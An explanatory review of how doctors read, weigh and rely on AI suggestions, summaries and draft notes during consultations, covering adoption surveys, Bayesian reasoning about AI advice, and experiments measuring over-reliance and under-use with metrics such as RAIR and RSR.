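# How Doctors Use and Trust AI Output Shown in the Patient Record During Consultations

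## What does a doctor see when AI output appears in the patient record?

A patient record is the electronic system in which a clinician reads a patient's history, writes notes and places orders. Doctors usually have it open while the patient is in the room. Clinical decision support, software that gives a clinician advice about a particular patient, has been part of these systems for decades, most familiarly as drug warnings. Newer tools use large language models (LLMs), which are AI models trained on text and able to read and write free prose. These tools show much more on the screen, such as suggested diagnoses, summaries of conversations with the patient and whole draft notes. AI output means anything an AI tool shows the clinician, from a coloured icon to a page of text.

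The doctor still makes the decision, so a correct suggestion has no effect if nobody reads it, and most harm from wrong suggestions comes from doctors acting on them. We therefore need to know more than a tool's accuracy to understand its effect on care.

### The consultation as work in the record

In an invented but ordinary visit, a 58-year-old woman has had a dry cough for three weeks. She takes simvastatin for her cholesterol and lisinopril for her blood pressure, and lisinopril can cause a dry cough. Her doctor opens the record, skims the medicine list and the last few notes, and calls her in. She explains why she has come. The doctor asks questions, types some of the answers, listens to her chest, then enters a diagnosis and orders an X-ray or writes a prescription. Often the doctor finishes the note after the patient leaves.

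Doctors spend a good part of a consultation working in the patient record. In *Electronic Health Record Time Allocation Among Primary Care Clinicians*, observers timed 211 primary care visits to 23 clinicians at the Veterans Health Administration, the US government's health service for military veterans. In-person visits lasted 23.9 minutes on average, and clinicians spent 35% of that time, a little over eight minutes, in the record, mostly writing notes and reading the chart. The share ranged from nearly 20% for some clinicians to over 50% for others. Doctors gave lower estimates in the survey reported in *Physicians' Use of Electronic Health Record Data Elements and Decision Support Tools*, where 302 cardiologists and general physicians typically put their record time during a visit at one to five minutes, with more before and after it. The two groups differ too much for a clean comparison,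 but self-reports of screen time probably warrant some caution.

Many doctors have far less time than this. *Drug use patterns at a Kenyan referral hospital* reports a mean consultation time of 4.26 minutes and a minimum of 2.1, though this was a busy hospital rather than a primary care clinic. Half a page of AI text takes about a minute to read, which is a small part of an American visit but nearly a quarter of the average consultation at the Kenyan hospital.

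Reading also takes attention away from the patient. In *Training residents in patient-centred communication and empathy*, observers scoring films of trainee doctors' consultations counted computer use as annoying if it happened while the patient was talking. And the software is often awkward to use. *The Impact of Digitalization on European General Practice* (Fuger, Niehoff and Zelko, 2026) reviewed 65 studies of what European general practitioners (GPs) think of their digital tools, including records. GPs in nearly all the studies used the tools, but in none did they rate them positively for ease of use. Only seven of the studies dealt with AI or decision support, so the finding mostly describes the software surrounding AI output.

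Doctors start thinking about the diagnosis early. *Additional Investigations and Referrals by Primary Care Physicians in Uncertain Clinical Situations* describes a simulated consultation, built by a team in Strasbourg, that asks doctors for their diagnostic ideas at five stages. The first comes when the patient has only stood up in the waiting room and said good morning. An AI suggestion may therefore reach a doctor before they have a diagnosis in mind or after they have settled on one.

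### Four kinds of AI output

Different kinds of AI output enter the sequence at different points. The table lists four kinds, along with general chatbots, which many doctors use but which are not part of the record.

| What the doctor sees | What the tool reads | When it appears | Must the doctor ask for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | What the doctor has just typed or ordered, plus stored data such as medicines, allergies and test results | During the visit, soon after the entry | No |
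| List of suggested diagnoses or treatments | Findings the doctor enters, or notes already in the record | Usually once there is some history to work from | Often, by pressing a button; some tools run unasked |
| Transcript or summary of a pre-visit AI interview | The patient's answers to the AI | Before the visit | No, but the doctor must open and read it |
| Draft note | A recording of the consultation | During the visit or just after it | The doctor starts the recording; the draft follows |
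| Chatbot in a separate window | What the doctor types or pastes in | Whenever the doctor turns to it | Yes |

The alert is the most familiar of these. If the doctor prescribes the antibiotic clarithromycin for the woman with the cough, a warning should come up, because taking it with simvastatin can damage muscle. Newer alerts cover more than drugs. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool in Nairobi clinics that checks the visit each time the clinician moves on from a field such as the complaint, the diagnosis or the medications. It shows a green tick, a yellow bell that the clinician may ignore, or a red pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before going on.

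An alert responds to something the doctor has already entered, while a list of suggestions offers options for a decision the doctor may not have made yet. For the cough, a list might contain a lingering viral cough, asthma, acid reflux and a side effect of lisinopril. The doctor then has to weigh these against each other and against the examination findings, which is more work than accepting or dismissing a single alert.

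In a pre-visit AI interview, the patient gives their history before seeing the doctor. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested AMIE, a Google system that interviewed patients by text chat up to five days before an urgent appointment at a Boston clinic. The doctor then received the transcript and a summary, including a list of possible diagnoses. A document that looks like a patient's history can therefore also contain diagnostic advice, and the doctor may read both before meeting the patient.

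An AI scribe records and transcribes the consultation, then drafts a clinical note for the doctor to correct and sign. The draft may recommend nothing, but if it leaves out that the cough began a week after the patient started lisinopril, and the doctor signs it, the next doctor to open the record will not find that fact there. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, use the term "propose-and-verify" for work like this, in which the AI produces a candidate and the human checks it. Of the 140 studies in their review, 88 dealt with diagnostic interpretation, such as reading scans, and only 11 with documentation and administration. Research on doctors and AI has therefore concentrated on a task rather unlike checking a note.

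Unlike all of these, a separate chatbot has only the doctor's question to work from unless it is connected to the record. If the doctor asks about a three-week dry cough and doesn't mention that the patient takes lisinopril, which can cause a dry cough, the chatbot can't find the drug in the medicine list. But a doctor who asks a chatbot has chosen the moment and wants an answer, which may not be true of a doctor who sees a pop-up.

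### Rules, predictive models and language models

Three different techniques can produce text or icons that look alike on the screen. One is a fixed rule written by people, such as "if the patient takes simvastatin and the doctor orders clarithromycin, show a warning." The rule gives the same result every time and covers only the situations its writers thought of.

A predictive model produces a number or a category from patterns in past patients' data. Hospitals use such models to estimate, for example, which inpatients are developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, or which patients are likely to return after discharge. The models may use machine learning or older statistical methods such as regression. A high score can appear without an explanation, and the doctor sees an alert only if the score crosses a threshold that someone has chosen.

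*A roadmap for medical large language models* describes LLMs that interpret clinical narratives, summarise long records and propose diagnoses from them, unlike earlier rule-based systems, which could not process unstructured text. An LLM could therefore pick up "cough started soon after the new tablets" from a typed note that no rule covers. It can also write a fluent, plausible sentence that is wrong, and the doctor may not be able to tell from the wording.

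Diagnostic aids are older than the electronic record. *Exploring Named Entity Recognition Potential* traces them to paper systems of the 1960s and 1970s that matched symptoms to possible diseases, including one by Lawrence Weed from 1968. Expert systems, which are programs that apply IF-THEN rules to specialist knowledge, came next. MYCIN, from the early 1970s, listed the bacteria that might be causing an infection and recommended treatment. CASNET advised on glaucoma, and its developers demonstrated it to eye specialists in 1976, according to *Clinical Reasoning and Knowledge Assessment of Rheumatology Residents Compared to AI Models*. DXplain, which appeared at Massachusetts General Hospital in 1986, gives doctors a list of diagnoses based on the findings they enter. By 2024 it held more than 2,680 disease profiles, according to *Dedicated AI Expert System vs Generative AI With Large Language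 Model*.

DXplain began as a stand-alone program, so a busy doctor had to leave the patient's chart and enter the case again. Decision support inside the record avoided some of that work, and a hospital in Salt Lake City was running an electronic version called HELP by the early 1980s. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 brought LLMs to wide notice. The Nairobi clinics went through much of this history in about five years. They had fixed rules in 2019–2020, then in early 2024 an LLM that clinicians consulted by pressing a button, and from January 2025 one that ran automatically in the background.

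### How many doctors use these tools

The best recent figure for primary care comes from a January 2026 survey of 1,004 UK GPs, reported in *Generative artificial intelligence adoption and the future of the primary care profession* (Blease, Garcia Sanchez and colleagues, 2026). It found that 52% used generative AI, the kind that produces new text, in clinical practice. An earlier survey had put the share at 20% in early 2024. The respondents were volunteers from a doctors' website, so the true national share could be well above or below 52%.

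Of the 522 GPs who used AI, 41% used a tool that documented the consultation as it happened. 28%, or about one in seven of all the GPs surveyed, used AI to list the conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms (differential diagnosis). ChatGPT was the most common tool, used by 67%, and it normally runs in its own window. A large part of current use therefore happens outside the record, where doctors see AI output only when they ask for it.

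American figures look higher. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) has a headline figure of 81%, but that includes physicians who were unsure which AI tools their practice offered. The share who had brought at least one AI application into their work was 72%. Only 17% used AI to assist with diagnosis, compared with 28% who used it for visit notes, charts or billing codes. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, estimate from a 2025 survey that 73% of US hospitals used AI to draft notes from recorded consultations and 54% used it for clinical decision support. A hospital counts as a user even if few of its doctors open the tool, so these percentages don't show what share of doctors use it. In all three surveys, AI that writes notes is more common than AI that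 suggests or supports a diagnosis.

### Trust, reliance and how they go wrong

*Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes trust from reliance, though people often use "trust" for both. Trust is the doctor's belief that the system is dependable, which a GP might report by ticking "agree" beside a statement that the tool gives sound advice. Reliance is behaviour, such as changing a prescription after reading the tool's suggestion that lisinopril may explain a cough. Strong and colleagues found that only 57 of their 140 studies measured trust, and 41 of those did so mainly by asking people about it. The answers may not match what doctors do, since a doctor may rate a tool poorly and still accept its suggestion at the end of a long clinic.

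Doctors rely on AI output appropriately when their reliance matches its quality. Over-reliance means following AI output when it is wrong, or failing to look for what it missed. For example, a doctor might prescribe antibiotics because the tool suggests pneumonia, although the chest is clear and nothing else points to infection. Under-use means leaving AI output unread, or setting it aside when it is right and would have improved the decision, as when the tool correctly names lisinopril but the doctor closes the window without looking. Under-use can be an understandable response to past errors. *Deciding with the machine* describes a ward nurse who, after dozens of false sepsis alerts over several weeks, dismisses each new one by reflex, a pattern known as alert fatigue.

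Automation bias, first described in aviation, is one cause of over-reliance. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, define it as the use of automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The doctor relies on the alert instead of checking. This leads to two types of error. In an error of commission, the doctor follows wrong advice, for example by withholding a safe medicine because of a false alarm. In an error of omission, the doctor misses a problem because the system did not flag it, for example by prescribing clarithromycin alongside simvastatin when no warning appears. Errors of omission are harder for the doctor to notice because there is no advice on the screen to disagree with. *MDEF-AI*, a framework for evaluating clinical AI, uses a separate term, "AI Omission Trust", for the habit of taking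 a missing alert or a low risk score as positive reassurance.

Anchoring means staying too close to the first diagnosis one sees or thinks of. *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies* lists a triage label, an early test result and another clinician's first impression among the anchors that researchers have documented. If a receptionist has typed "chest infection" beside a patient's name, the doctor may keep treating an infection even after the examination gives no support for one. An AI summary that opens with a probable diagnosis could have the same effect because it comes first, even on a doctor who has a low opinion of AI.

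## How does AI advice enter a doctor's reasoning?

Suppose a woman in her thirties tells her doctor that it burns when she passes urine. The doctor probably thinks of a bladder infection before she has finished the sentence, along with one or two alternatives, such as vaginitis or a sexually transmitted infection of the urethra. These early hypotheses shape the next questions. Asking about vaginal discharge helps more than asking further about the burning, because all three conditions cause burning, but discharge is common in vaginitis and unusual in a bladder infection. After learning a few such facts, the doctor stops asking questions and prescribes, orders a test or waits, usually while still far from certain. A laboratory culture would settle whether there is an infection, but it takes two to four days.

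Experienced doctors skip some of these steps. For a master's thesis, *Understanding AI's Impact on Clinical Decision-Making*, Mehri (2025) mapped the reasoning of 14 primary care clinicians in Ontario from interviews a colleague had conducted. The clinicians described how they would handle two cases with their ordinary patient record open: a 48-year-old woman with a suspected urinary infection and a 29-year-old woman with severe anxiety. Mehri placed each account on a "decision ladder", a diagram that runs from noticing a problem, through gathering information and comparing options, to carrying out a plan. She then marked where clinicians skipped steps.

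In the urinary case, about six of the 14 clinicians relied on a test done before the visit, or assumed the infection was uncomplicated without ruling out things like pregnancy. About five reused whichever antibiotic had worked last time. Clinicians put more work into the anxiety case, reading back through old notes and letting the patient talk. Skipping steps in reasoning is often part of expertise, but it gives the doctor fewer chances to notice that the first idea was wrong.

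### Advice before, during and after the doctor's own judgement

Advice on the screen before the patient speaks can become the doctor's first hypothesis. In the second half of the Ontario interviews, clinicians went through the same two cases using a mock-up of a record that an AI had filled in before the visit. The mock-up showed suggested actions with confidence scores and options to approve, edit or decline them.

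In the urinary case, clinicians took the old shortcuts about as often as before and added two new ones. Seven accepted the AI's treatment recommendation without working through the case again, assuming it was based on good data. Three relied on the AI's summary instead of interviewing the patient in depth. Clinicians resisted the AI's advice more in the anxiety case. One felt the suggested outcome was "jumping the gun a little bit", and checking the AI's suggestions added work. Even so, six left tasks such as interpreting laboratory results to the AI. The number who would repeat a drug that had worked before rose from four to six, particularly when the AI summary supported doing so.

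These counts are rough because Mehri inferred some of the shortcuts from what clinicians said about their usual practice, and everyone saw the ordinary record before the mock-up. Nobody scored the decisions as right or wrong. The interviews help identify where AI output might replace a step of reasoning, but not how often that would happen with a real patient in the room or whether the patient would be worse off.

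When AI advice appears during a consultation, the doctor already has some hypotheses but is still choosing what to ask. The advice could bring up a forgotten diagnosis while there is still time to ask about it, or it could lead the doctor to stop asking questions too early. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* is a randomised study in which physicians interviewed simulated patients by voice. It hypothesised that physicians with the AI would make more correct diagnoses, but would also submit more wrong ones that matched an incorrect suggestion on the screen.

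AI advice that comes after the doctor has made a judgment works as a second opinion. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* examined the diagnosis of air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, which can be hard to see on an X-ray. Emergency physicians missed some of the subtle cases, and after an AI alert they chose to order a CT scan in about two-thirds of those. All the AI output was correct, so the study doesn't show how the physicians would have handled a false alarm.

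Researchers like this last arrangement because it records the doctor's answer both before and after the advice. The Danish and American experiments described below both use it. But a doctor who has already committed to an answer may treat advice differently from one who sees it when opening the record, and only trials that vary the order can measure the difference.

### How far should the doctor move?

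A doctor may change their mind too little or too much after reading AI advice. The usual standard for judging this is Bayes' rule, which gives the probability a person should assign to a hypothesis after seeing new evidence.

In an invented example, a doctor judges from a woman's symptoms that she has a 40% chance of a urinary infection. An AI tool then gives a positive signal. The tool has a sensitivity of 80%, so it flags 80% of patients who have an infection, and a specificity of 80%, so it correctly clears 80% of those who don't. Among 100 women like her, 40 have an infection, and the tool flags 32 of them. It also wrongly flags 12 of the other 60. Since 32 of the 44 positive signals are correct, the doctor should now put the chance of infection at about 73%. After a negative signal, the chance would be 8 in 56, or about 14%.

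The same calculation is shorter in odds:

odds after the signal = odds before the signal × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more often a signal appears in people with the infection than in people without it. For a positive signal, it is sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity), here 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4. Multiplying odds of 40 to 60, or 0.67, by 4 gives odds of 2.67, which is again a probability of 73%. For a negative signal, the ratio is (1 − sensitivity) ÷ specificity, here 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25.

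Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, and lets researchers attach a weight, β, to the signal:

log(odds after) = log(odds before) + β × log(likelihood ratio)

A doctor who follows Bayes' rule has a β of 1, and one who ignores the signal has a β of 0. If the positive signal moves the doctor's estimate only from 40% to 45%, β is about 0.15, which is far too low. A jump to 95% gives a β of about 2.4, which is far too high. A doctor might also wrongly assume that because the tool is right 80% of the time, the chance of infection must be 80%. That is close to the correct answer here, but it would be badly wrong for a patient whose initial chance of infection was 5%, which the same signal should raise only to about 17%.

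To use the rule, doctors need to know how accurate the advice is, but a diagnosis that an LLM suggests in free text rarely comes with a sensitivity and a specificity. The advice also needs to be new evidence, and often it is not. If the tool based its answer partly on the burning, and the doctor has already used the burning to arrive at 40%, multiplying the odds by the full ratio counts that symptom twice.

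After judging how likely an infection is, the doctor still has to decide whether to prescribe antibiotics. Suppose treating a real infection brings a benefit B, and giving antibiotics to someone without one does harm H, including the contribution to antibiotic resistance. If p is the chance of infection, treatment is worthwhile on average when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × H. This is true when p is above H ÷ (B + H), which is called the treatment threshold.

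If B and H are equal, the threshold is 50%. The doctor who moved to 73% prescribes and the one who stopped at 45% doesn't, although both moved in the direction of the advice. If the woman had type 1 diabetes, which makes a complicated infection more likely, and B were therefore twice H, the threshold would drop to 33%. Her doctor would already prescribe at 40%, so a positive signal wouldn't change the treatment. A negative signal should change it, because it should lower the chance of infection to 14%. A doctor who gives negative signals too little weight will continue antibiotics that they should have stopped for a patient like her.

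### The Danish experiment

*AI adoption by human experts* (Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich, 2026), a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, measured these weights in 372 Danish primary care physicians. Their clinics made up 21.5% of all such clinics in the country and looked much like the rest in national registers. Each physician read six cases of women aged 22 to 35 with urinary symptoms, half of whom had type 1 diabetes. For each case, the physician estimated the chance of infection and said whether they would prescribe antibiotics. They then saw a positive or negative result and answered both questions again.

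Of the physicians, 193 read that the result came from a urine dipstick, a test strip they use routinely. The other 179 read that it came from an AI tool that predicted the laboratory culture from the patient's history and current dipstick. The tool was hypothetical. The study randomized which source each physician saw and whether each result was positive. Both groups read that the result had a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 60%, so a difference between the groups should come from how physicians regard the source.

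The lower specificity makes this signal weaker than the one in the invented example. A negative result is more informative than a positive one because it divides the odds of infection by three, while a positive result doubles them. A physician who initially puts the probability of infection at 40% should raise it to 57% after a positive result or lower it to 18% after a negative one.

| | Dipstick label | AI label |
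|---|---|---|
| Average change in estimated chance of infection | 18.5 points | about 10.9 points |
| Cases in which the estimate did not change at all | 6.5% | 20.3% |
| Physicians who moved less than 3 points in most cases | 6.7% | 34.1% |
| Weight (β) on a positive result | 1.07 | 0.87 |
| Weight (β) on a negative result | 1.12 | 0.55 |
| Planned antibiotics dropped after a negative result | 40% | about 25% |

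On average, physicians changed their estimates 41% less when the result was labeled as AI. About a third of the physicians practically ignored the AI, but the others gave a positive AI result at least as much weight as physicians gave a positive dipstick.

Physicians who did use the AI mistakenly shifted their judgments about as much after a negative result as after a positive one, as if the two were equally informative. Physicians with the dipstick label correctly shifted more after a negative result. Across the whole AI group, the weight of 0.87 on positive results is not statistically distinguishable from 1, so only the error on negative results is clear.

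Prescribing followed the same pattern. After a positive result, the two groups did not clearly differ. After a negative one, physicians prescribed in about 18% of cases with the AI label and 14% with the dipstick label, a gap that could be due to chance (p = 0.09). Better evidence comes from cases in which the physician had planned to prescribe before seeing the result. A negative dipstick led them to drop the antibiotic 40% of the time, and a negative AI result about 25% of the time. That comparison rests on only 210 cases, but doubt about the AI seems to have led to more antibiotics. Huang and colleagues did not decide which of the imaginary patients were really infected, so they can't say that any particular prescription was wrong.

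A second part of the experiment tested double counting. Physicians saw three more cases, all with mild symptoms, and this time the AI and dipstick results appeared together and always agreed. Some physicians learned, with a reminder on every decision screen, that the AI had already taken the dipstick into account, while the others learned that it had not. By Bayes' rule, the first group should have changed their estimates by about 7 points less than the second, because the dipstick gave them little or nothing new, but the difference was 0.2 points.

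The redundant dipstick result also affected treatment. In cases with the same symptoms, physicians prescribed about 8% of the time after a positive AI result alone, and about 16% when the redundant positive dipstick appeared beside it. The same concern applies to the patient record, where an AI summary may draw on test results that the doctor can see a few lines further down, and the doctor can easily mistake the agreement for independent confirmation.

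### Why the label mattered

The paper's explanation is that physicians have learned a rule for the dipstick but not for the AI. Medical students learn that a negative result on a highly sensitive test helps to rule a disease out, and Danish doctors learn this about the dipstick specifically. Reading two percentages about an unfamiliar tool did not have the same effect. A general tendency to play down strong evidence would not explain the results, because it should have affected the dipstick too. General caution about AI would not explain them either, because the physicians who used the tool gave its positive results full weight.

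Written comments from the third of physicians who ignored the AI suggest that they distrusted the tool and how it reached its answer. One wrote, "I don't trust AI yet". Physicians who mentioned that the tool drew on more data than they had were more likely to use it. Those who used it tended to work in clinics with fewer telephone consultations and more microscopy, but age, sex and familiarity with generative AI made no clear difference.

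The missing-rule explanation fits the numbers well, but it remains an inference. A direct test would teach some physicians a rule for reading the AI result and check whether they then gave negative results enough weight. The physicians' caution was also not necessarily an error. Bayes' rule sets the standard only if they believed the stated accuracy, and a physician who doubted that an unknown tool really had a sensitivity of 80% had reason to adjust their estimate less. Huang and colleagues found that physicians responded more strongly to positive results when the stated accuracy was higher, so they were clearly reading the figures, though they may still have discounted them. Nobody received feedback on how the tool performed, so the experiment describes a first encounter, and months of use could change physicians' responses in either direction.

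### Fifty American physicians and a filmed patient

An older experiment, *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (Goh, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), found that doctors were much more willing to change their minds. It used GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, so its results show how doctors responded to early chatbot advice but are a poor guide to the quality of advice today.

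Fifty US physicians watched a film of an actor playing a retired patient who had felt oddly tired and short of breath after a walk. They looked at an electrocardiogram (ECG), a tracing of the heart's electrical activity, and answered four multiple-choice questions. After each of the first two answers, they read a response GPT-4 had produced in advance, and after each of the last two, they could ask GPT-4 their own questions. They could then revise each answer.

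The first question was what to do with the patient now. Only 12% of physicians chose the correct answer, which was to give a full dose of aspirin and refer the patient to the emergency department. 62% chose daily low-dose aspirin and a stress test within two or three days, and 26% chose to see the patient again in a week. Across all four questions, average scores rose from 47% to 65% among physicians who saw a white man play the patient, and from 63% to 80% among those who saw a Black woman. Many of the gains came on the first question.

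Goh and colleagues gave all 50 physicians in their randomized controlled trial the AI's advice and randomized only which actor each physician saw. No group reconsidered the questions without the advice, so we can't tell how many physicians would have corrected themselves anyway. GPT-4 also worked from a written summary that described the ECG changes, which some physicians seem to have missed on the image. Goh and colleagues think this mattered little, because the patient's risk category would have been the same without those changes. The experiment does show that doctors will give up a first answer after reading a chatbot's response, at least on one case with a researcher watching.

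The two experiments don't show that Americans trust AI more than Danes do, because the tasks and the form of the AI's advice both differed. GPT-4 answered the American physicians in prose, and they could question it on half of the items, whereas the Danish physicians saw only a positive or negative result.

Rising scores also don't show that the American physicians could tell good advice from bad. Measuring that requires counting separately how often doctors who start out wrong accept correct advice (relative AI reliance, or RAIR) and how often doctors who start out right resist wrong advice (relative self-reliance, or RSR). The chest-pain case could easily have produced wrong advice. When Goh and colleagues put the same case to ChatGPT in May 2024, it sometimes recommended the stress test instead of the emergency department. The stress test was the initial answer of 62% of the physicians,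 who would have read the advice as confirmation.

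## How can one tell whether a doctor relied on the AI appropriately?

Researchers often judge reliance by whatever is easiest to measure, such as how much doctors say they trust the tool, how often they agree with it, or how much their average accuracy improves. All three can look good even if doctors cannot tell right advice from wrong.

### Trust scores and behaviour

In the study by Küper and colleagues, 223 dermatologists judged whether skin lesions in 24 images were benign or malignant, first alone and then with AI advice that was wrong on five of the images. Afterwards they rated their agreement with statements such as "I believe in the system". Dermatologists who reported more trust tended to follow the AI more, but trust explained only about 6% of the variation in how far they moved towards its advice. They also tended to accept more of the right advice and resist less of the wrong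 advice. A doctor with a high trust score could therefore be one the AI often helps or one it often misleads.

Behaviour can also change while trust scores stay the same. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) asked 199 people recruited online to decide whether hotel reviews were fake. Some saw only the AI's verdict, while others also saw the words behind it highlighted. When participants were initially wrong and the AI was right, they switched to its answer 39% of the time with the highlights and 30% without. Average trust was almost identical in the two groups, at 4.40 and 4.45 out of 7.

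### Eight possible outcomes

To measure behaviour, researchers need to know what the doctor thought before seeing the AI's advice. Chanda, Wies and colleagues recorded this in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (August 2026). They tested CORA, a system that searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook, uses an LLM to answer a question and shows the passages it used.

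Forty-six physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice dermatology questions. They first chose an answer alone. They then saw CORA's answer with its cited passages, rated whether each passage supported that answer, and kept or changed their own. Across the 736 decisions, accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

The doctor's first answer, the AI's answer and the doctor's final answer can each be right or wrong, which gives eight possible outcomes. The table shows how many times each outcome occurred for the CORA questions and for the skin images that the 223 dermatologists judged. Some of the CORA counts come from subtracting one published figure from another.

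| Doctor's first answer | AI's answer | Doctor's final answer | What happened | CORA questions | Skin images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Doctor stayed wrong, with no right advice to take | 44 | 543 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Doctor found the right answer despite wrong advice | 0 | 3 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-use | 61 | 1,245 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Doctor accepted right advice | 110 | 139 |
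| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | 17 | 82 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Doctor resisted wrong advice | 31 | 487 |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Doctor dropped a right answer that the AI shared | 6 | 6 |
| Right | Right | Right | Doctor and AI agreed throughout | 467 | 2,847 |

In the table, physicians' final answers matched CORA's in at least 577 of the 736 decisions (78%). But in 467 of those decisions, the physician had chosen the right answer before seeing CORA's, so the match is not evidence of reliance.

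A better measure counts only the cases where the doctor and the AI first disagreed. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) uses the term "switch fraction" for the share of these cases in which the person switches to the AI's answer. On the CORA questions, either the physician or CORA was right in 219 disagreements, and physicians gave up their own answer in 127 of those (58%). This figure doesn't separate good changes from bad ones: 110 of the 127 were for the better and 17 for the worse.

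Average accuracy also combines gains and losses. Physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones, for a net gain of 87. Doctors can also score well on accuracy without thinking at all. CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%, so physicians who copied every answer, including all of CORA's mistakes, would have scored about five points higher than these physicians did.

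### Calculating RAIR and RSR

Schemmer and colleagues proposed relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR) to measure the two kinds of success separately. Both measures exclude cases in which the doctor's initial answer and the AI's answer were both right or both wrong, because switching to the AI's answer could not have changed whether the doctor was right.

On the CORA questions, when physicians were initially wrong and CORA was right, they accepted its advice in 110 of 171 cases, a RAIR of 64.3%. When they were initially right and CORA was wrong, they resisted its advice in 31 of 48 cases, an RSR of 64.6%. The RSR is less certain because it is based on fewer decisions, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 51% to 78%.

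Physicians abandoned 23 right answers, but only 17 of these count against RSR. In the other six, CORA had given the same right answer as the physician, so wrong advice from CORA can't explain the change. A cited passage may have raised a doubt, or the physician may have clicked on the wrong option. Counting all 23 as cases where CORA's wrong answers misled a physician would overstate the number by about a third.

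Adding RAIR and RSR gives a rough check on whether doctors can tell good advice from bad. If a doctor switches to the AI's answer in 60% of disagreements, regardless of whether the AI is right, RAIR will be about 60% and RSR about 40%, for a total of about 100%. A total clearly above 100% means the doctor switches more often when the AI is right than when it is wrong. On the CORA questions the total is 129%, so the physicians could tell the difference to some extent, though far from perfectly.

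For the skin images, RAIR was only 10% and RSR was 86%. The total of 96% suggests no such ability, but the scoring may have hidden some. Dermatologists gave their answers on a scale from 0 (definitely benign) to 100 (definitely malignant), and Küper and colleagues counted anything from 41 to 60 as wrong. A dermatologist who moved from 30 to 55 on a malignant lesion after correct advice was therefore still counted as wrong. Dermatologists did move slightly further along the scale towards correct advice than towards wrong advice.

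Like average accuracy, a single combined score for appropriate reliance can hide how often people override wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to AI advice raised a combined measure of appropriate reliance by two to four percentage points, but participants overrode wrong advice no more often with explanations (37.7%) than without (40.0%).

RAIR and RSR don't show how much a doctor should rely on the AI overall. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates the problem of following the AI too often or too rarely from the problem of failing to tell which advice is good. In the 219 CORA disagreements where one side was right, physicians ended with the right answer 141 times. Always siding with CORA would have given 171 right answers, and perfect judgement all 219. Physicians who couldn't recognise CORA's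 mistakes would therefore have done better to defer to it every time.

Guo and colleagues' proposed framework can also weight serious errors more heavily. RAIR and RSR do not, so they count abandoning a correct diagnosis of melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, the same as abandoning a correct diagnosis of a harmless rash.

### When a citation seems to support the answer

The overall figures for CORA combine decisions that differed greatly. Chanda and colleagues divided the decisions by whether the physician had judged that at least one cited passage supported CORA's answer.

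| | No passage judged supportive | At least one passage judged supportive |
|---|---|---|
| RAIR (accepted right advice) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 93 of 121 (76.9%) |
| RSR (resisted wrong advice) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |

When physicians saw no support, they rejected nearly all of CORA's wrong answers but also most of its right ones. When they saw support, they abandoned a right answer in 15 of the 23 cases where CORA was wrong. These cases account for 15 of the study's 17 over-reliance errors.

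Physicians had reason to give the citations some weight. When CORA and a physician disagreed and one of them was right, CORA was right 84% of the time if the physician saw support in the citations and 67% of the time otherwise. But a passage can discuss the right disease or drug without containing the fact that answers the question, and Chanda and colleagues think physicians often missed that difference. They suspect that other displays, such as confidence scores, could mislead physicians in the same way.

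The two RSR figures are imprecise because they rest on only 25 and 23 decisions. The 95% confidence interval for the 34.8% figure runs from 17% to 53%, and that figure would have moved by about ten points if two or three physicians had decided differently.

The study also did not randomise whether the passages seemed supportive. Physicians rated them after seeing CORA's answer, so those it had already persuaded may have read the passages more generously. Harder questions might also have made wrong answers more convincing and physicians less certain. To test whether apparent support causes over-reliance, Chanda and colleagues suggest pairing right and wrong answers with passages that support the answer, only match its topic or contradict it, and including a further set of answers without citations.

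Like the American chest-pain experiment, the study had no group that reconsidered its answers without the AI. Reconsidering alone probably improved the answers little, since no physician found the right answer in the 44 decisions where the physician's first answer and CORA's answer were both wrong. However, those may have been the hardest questions, and the physicians had CORA's wrong answer on the screen.

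The setting was a quiz, with no patient and no live record. The physicians had agreed not to look anything up elsewhere, and their invitation did not mention that some of CORA's answers would be wrong. The quiz also drew only on questions for which CORA's search had classified the material it found as sufficient, fewer than half of those available. Doctors in a clinic would meet cases that are harder for the system and have less time to read the passages.

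### When nobody records the first opinion

Ordinary consultations usually leave no record of what the doctor thought before reading the AI output. Without that record, nobody can calculate RAIR or RSR, and the measures used instead can be badly misleading.

In the CORA study, CORA was wrong in 92 decisions, and the physician's final answer was wrong in 61 of them. In 44 of those 61, the physician was already wrong before seeing CORA's answer. The physician gave up a right answer in only 17. Without the physicians' first answers, an analyst might conclude that wrong advice misled them 66% of the time.

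*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance. In 20 of them, participants gave a first answer before seeing the AI's advice. But 20 of the 22 recruited lay people rather than people with expertise in the task or in AI, so most of this research shows little about doctors.

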